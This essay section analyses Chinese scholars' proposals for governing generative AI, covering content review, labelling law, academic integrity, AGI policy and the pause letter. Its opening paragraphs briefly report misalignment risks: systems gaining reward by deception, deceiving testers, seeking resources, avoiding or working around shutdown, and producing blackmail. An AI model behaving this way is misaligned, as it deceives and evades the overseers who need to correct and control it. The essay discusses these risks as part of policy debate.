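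The strongest reply to Liu Yongmou is that AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai et al., 2021), published before ChatGPT, traced the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. The first two require no consciousness. In her talk at the Shanghai forum, Yan Hongxiu listed four ways alignment can fail, none of which requires consciousness either. Training can be defective, a system can learn to get its reward by deception, and it can carry a goal over wrongly to new situations. It may also take intermediate steps such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, whatever its makers intended, because these help with almost any goal.

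Another speaker, Young E. Rhee of Dongguk University in South Korea, offered Liu some support. Rhee argued that goals grow out of a being's lived experience and that a superintelligence would be constrained by its material conditions. But a program can do harm without goals of that kind, for example if training has taught it to produce blackmail in some circumstances.

Liu's 2023 choice theory, which uses the smartphone as an example, doesn't easily account for an AI system that deceives the people testing it or works around a shutdown. A phone does nothing to stop its owner from putting it down, but the developers of such a system could sincerely want control and still not have it. Liu and Wang say the key is to regulate developers. Regulation helps with companies that don't care enough about safety, but a company that does care also needs technical methods that work.

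## What he recommends for governing generative AI in China

Liu and Wang call for regulating developers but say little about what regulators should require of them. Liu's most detailed proposal came two years earlier and addresses a more ordinary danger. In the AIGC essay, Liu and Wu complain that governance has concentrated on safety, law and ethics and paid too little attention to learning, education and creative work. They want a review mechanism (审查机制) for AIGC to protect the "scientific spirit", which includes caring about the difference between fact and invention.

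### The review mechanism

Liu and Wu start from Article 10 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and other Chinese departments issued in July 2023. It requires companies that provide these services to state whom they are for and what they are for, and to guide users towards a rational understanding of the technology. Companies must also take effective steps to stop minors from relying on it too much or becoming addicted. Liu and Wu add four proposals. They rarely name who should act, but the candidates are fairly obvious:

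- Lawmakers should write a complete set of laws and regulations against the abuse of AIGC.
- The software industry should build better tools for detecting AI text, and universities and journals should update their plagiarism checks.
- Schools and universities should teach students academic integrity, and teachers should learn to recognise work done with ChatGPT.
- AI companies should train their models to talk users out of breaking the rules. If a user carries on regardless, the system should report it automatically, so that someone can hold the user to account later.

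China already had much of the law they asked for. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and make the provider responsible for generated content as its producer. Providers who discover illegal content must stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report it.

But China still has no general AI law. *中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation"), published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* in June 2026, reports that China has committed to more research on such a law and to moving the drafting forward. It warns against building the law around a list of risks, because risks differ with the stage of the technology, what a system can do and where people use it. Liu and Wu are open to this criticism because "abuse" could mean anything from a student's essay to a large fraud, and they don't separate the cases that need a new law from those a university can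 handle.

Guo Jianan (2026), in a paper on the risks of AI-generated content, goes a little further, proposing security audits of algorithms and different levels of regulation for different uses. Liang Zheng, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, had already suggested such levels to Shen Qiusha of *Wenhui Daily* in May 2023, with caution or strict control in high-risk fields and only a label for ordinary office work and entertainment. Liu and Wu could use the same idea to recommend stricter review for medical advice and scientific papers than for birthday poems.

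The rules on detecting AI-generated content have changed a great deal since the essay. Measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 require such content to be labelled when it is produced, so others don't have to guess afterwards. A chat service must put a visible notice on the text and a hidden label in the file's metadata. People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check for hidden labels and other signs and warn readers.

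This answers much of Liu and Wu's complaint that detection lagged behind generation, but a student can still retype a paragraph or run a freely available model that adds no labels. Universities will therefore keep using detection software, which makes mistakes, so a detector's score shouldn't be enough to convict anyone of cheating. Asking students to explain their essays in person would be fairer and harder to evade.

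Rules on academic integrity also predated the essay. In December 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology published guidance that told researchers to label AI-generated content, not to list AI as an author and not to have it write their grant applications directly. Liu and Wu don't mention this guidance. Problems continued after it was published. Wang Meihua (2026) reports in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* that more and more teachers see obvious traces of AI in homework and papers and fear that students will lose the ability to think independently.

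That fear is about dependence, which labelling doesn't prevent. A student can follow the labelling rules by declaring that a chatbot wrote an essay and still learn nothing. Article 10 addresses dependence only among minors, although the draft of April 2023 had required providers to guard against over-reliance by users in general. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI companions that would make providers watch for dependence in adults as well, and remind users to take a break after two hours. Those rules were about emotional attachment, so they would do little for an undergraduate who has a chatbot do every assignment. Liu and Wu quote Article 10 without mentioning that it covers only minors, although their own "AI dependence syndrome" has no age limit.

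Automatic reporting is the weakest of the four proposals. Under the Interim Measures, a provider who finds someone using the service for illegal activity must already warn the user, restrict or close the account, keep records and report to the authorities. Liu and Wu seem to want something similar for academic misconduct. But a request for 2,000 words on Kant is cheating for one user and proper for another, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. To report users, a company would also have to find out where they study, and so collect far more personal data than it needs to run a chatbot.

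Liu and Wu want to give a model morality through training, which is also in some tension with Liu's article on alignment. According to the summary minogame published, Liu doubted in that article that there was any settled set of values to give a machine. The two positions can be reconciled if the training covers only written rules, such as a ban on invented data.

### A popular science article with a false claim

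Suppose a writer who runs a health account on a Chinese social media platform asks a chatbot for an article on shortsightedness in children. The chatbot's article cites a made-up trial in which vitamin D tablets cut the risk by half. The writer believes the claim and posts the article.

Liu and Wu's mechanism would probably miss this. The writer hasn't asked for anything improper, so nothing would prompt the model to dissuade or report her. A plagiarism check would find no match because the text is new. A detector might identify the article as machine-written, but it wouldn't reveal that the trial doesn't exist. Integrity lessons might have taught her to look the trial up, if she had taken any. A law against abuse would apply only if it covered carelessness.

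The rules now in force do somewhat better. The Interim Measures require the chatbot's provider to take effective steps to make its output more accurate and reliable. The April 2023 draft would have required output to be true and accurate, which no company could have guaranteed. The provider must also label the text, and the writer must declare it when she posts. If she pastes it into the platform's editor without the notice, the hidden label is lost and the platform has to rely on other traces. If the labelling works, readers see that AI produced the article, but they still don't know that the claim is false, and some will buy the tablets.

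The most useful rule for this case is in China's revised law on popularising science, in force since December 2024, which forbids false content in popular science. It requires platforms to act when they find users spreading such content, and government departments to correct false information that spreads widely and does serious harm. The law therefore covers the invented trial, but someone has to notice it first, probably after thousands of people have read the article.

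Neither scheme requires a person to check the claim before publication. An editor with ten minutes and a medical database could find that the trial doesn't exist. Checking every post would be impossible and would give the checkers enormous power, but a platform could require a named reviewer for health articles from large accounts. That would protect the scientific spirit better than finding out whether a machine wrote the sentence.

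If a child came to harm from the tablets, someone would also have to pay. According to the blog's summary of the alignment article, Liu argued that with self-driving cars, who bears responsibility for an accident matters much more than how the car resolves a moral dilemma. The blogger agreed, but didn't want developers who had made an honest effort to carry too much of the blame, and suggested an insurance fund paid for by the state and those who profit from the models. Such a fund would get money to victims quickly, but it would also weaken developers' reasons to be careful unless those with worse records paid more. Liu's principle fits the Interim Measures, which put responsibility on the provider, but it provides no way to divide the cost between the provider, the platform and a writer who checked nothing.

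### Weighing claims about AGI

Liu's other main recommendation of 2024 is that policymakers weigh the competing claims about AGI and then look for a "dialectical" path of development suited to China's conditions. He is concerned that officials could make bad policy by believing a company's exaggerations or taking a frightening forecast as fact.

This method is sensible, and it applies his critical weighing to policy. Suppose a company offers a city an "AGI" to run its hospital bookings. Without settling what AGI is, officials could ask which tasks the system has done in other hospitals, how often it failed, who measured this and what happens to patients when it goes wrong. They could also run it beside the existing system for a few months before deciding.

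Chinese regulation already works this way to some extent. The Interim Measures define generative AI by what it produces, so they cover a company whether or not its model is "general". The nominalist dilemma is therefore less of a problem for regulation than for research funding or industrial policy, where a government can spend a great deal of money on something because of its label. The advice about China's conditions is harder to apply, because officials could cite it in favour of nearly anything they already wanted to do. It could support faster development because the country has a large industry to modernise, or slower development because schooling is so unequal.

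### Steering, slowing and the pause letter

Liu mostly wants AI development steered rather than limited or slowed. He and Wu write that responsible use would build trust in AIGC and help it develop "forward and towards good". He took the same approach in his 2023 essay on choice. He also wants some limits. According to the summary of the alignment article, he holds that only humans should make rules, and that people should control AI's development and stop it from going in directions that may harm humanity. The only such direction he has clearly named is superintelligence, which he called a dangerous fantasy in 2025, and he has not listed uses to ban.

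In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the best-known proposal to slow down, an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Cao Siqi (2023) reported in the *Global Times* in April that more than 13,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No dated comment by Liu on the letter is known. His choice theory would allow for a pause if people wanted one enough, but his confidence that the technology would keep developing suggests he wouldn't have expected one.

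Zeng Yi did sign the letter. He told *Wenhui Daily* that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were all building large models but few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought six months was too short to deal with the risks but much better than no preparation. He didn't see signing as opposition to AI, and a June 2023 essay, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, likewise presents the letter as a way to keep AI's development steady and healthy.

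Zeng and Liu agree on more than the signature suggests. Zeng also said in 2023 that current AI was a tool without real understanding, which could assist human decisions but couldn't take responsibility for them. He wanted cities to keep places where nobody needs AI, and people to be free to refuse it. These ideas would be a good addition to Liu's proposals on dependence, because people can hardly choose to stop using a technology if they need it to see a doctor.

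Liu and Zeng differ over superintelligence. In his 2026 interview in China Daily, Zeng argued that developers shouldn't lower safety guardrails for fear of weakening a model, and that it was better to slow down a bit than to risk something irreversible. He called for an international institution to coordinate safety, and said countries with advanced AI had the greater duty. He also expects present methods of training on human feedback to fail with superintelligence, and hopes that it will develop its own empathy and altruism. Liu wants humans to keep rule-making for themselves, so he would presumably find that alarming.

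Zeng's advice is easier to apply than Liu's in one respect, because a regulator can hold back a model until its developer has finished a safety assessment. Liu's advice to "stop harmful directions" leaves unclear when the regulator should act. But Zeng's hope for an altruistic machine is as vague as anything in Liu's writing, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine is altruistic.

Xue Lan, who heads the institute at Tsinghua where Liang works and chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, is more interested in getting AI into use. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he argues that the technology has developed much faster than the institutions it needs. He compares today's models to the engines of early cars, which changed society only once there were roads, petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights. He says AI needs rules on data ownership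 and liability for failures, along with audits, certification and controlled trials. He notes that reports of AI reading medical images better than doctors appeared years ago, but it is still hard to decide who takes final responsibility when a life is at stake.

Like Xue, Liu and Wu say that technology involves social choices and institutions, but Xue is much clearer about which institutions to build. He sees the Chinese public's favourable view of AI as an advantage, while Liu and Wu worry that people will worship AI. Both could be right, since the trust that gets people to try a medical chatbot may also stop them from checking what it tells them. Xue wants AI literacy education for the whole population, and Liu and Wu's programme would be a reasonable place to start.

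### Who would control the reviewers?

A review mechanism gives power to whoever runs it. Experts who decide what counts as sound science can favour their own schools and silence rivals, and officials can use the same system against criticism they dislike. minogame made the point more bluntly in reply to Liu, asking how people who were themselves "chaotic" could write good rules for AI.

Liu's work on technical governance offers much of an answer, since he wants the law and society to keep experts in check. Applied to AIGC, this would mean that reviewers have a narrow task and publish their reasons, and that writers can appeal to someone other than the reviewer. The task has to stay narrow because a system's purpose can expand, as it did when the health code led to a "civility code". A system that reports students for cheating could easily start reporting them for what they ask about.

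Parts of his proposal also conflict with his own principles. Automatic reporting singles out individual users, which breaks his and Tan's rule that governance deals with people as groups. And if contemporaries often reject original ideas, as he and Seredkina wrote, a panel of experts will sometimes reject a true one. Reviewers would do less harm if they checked only things that anyone can verify, such as whether a cited trial exists, and did not judge disputed theories.

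Liu's recommendations leave open who decides how far review should go. He would set the limit by critical weighing, but in practice experts would do much of this. Liu is one of them, and Yang Qingfeng and colleagues list him as an expert adviser on their July 2026 report about the risks of superintelligence. Teachers, writers and students would need a real say in setting the limits, and Liu hasn't explained how they would get it.
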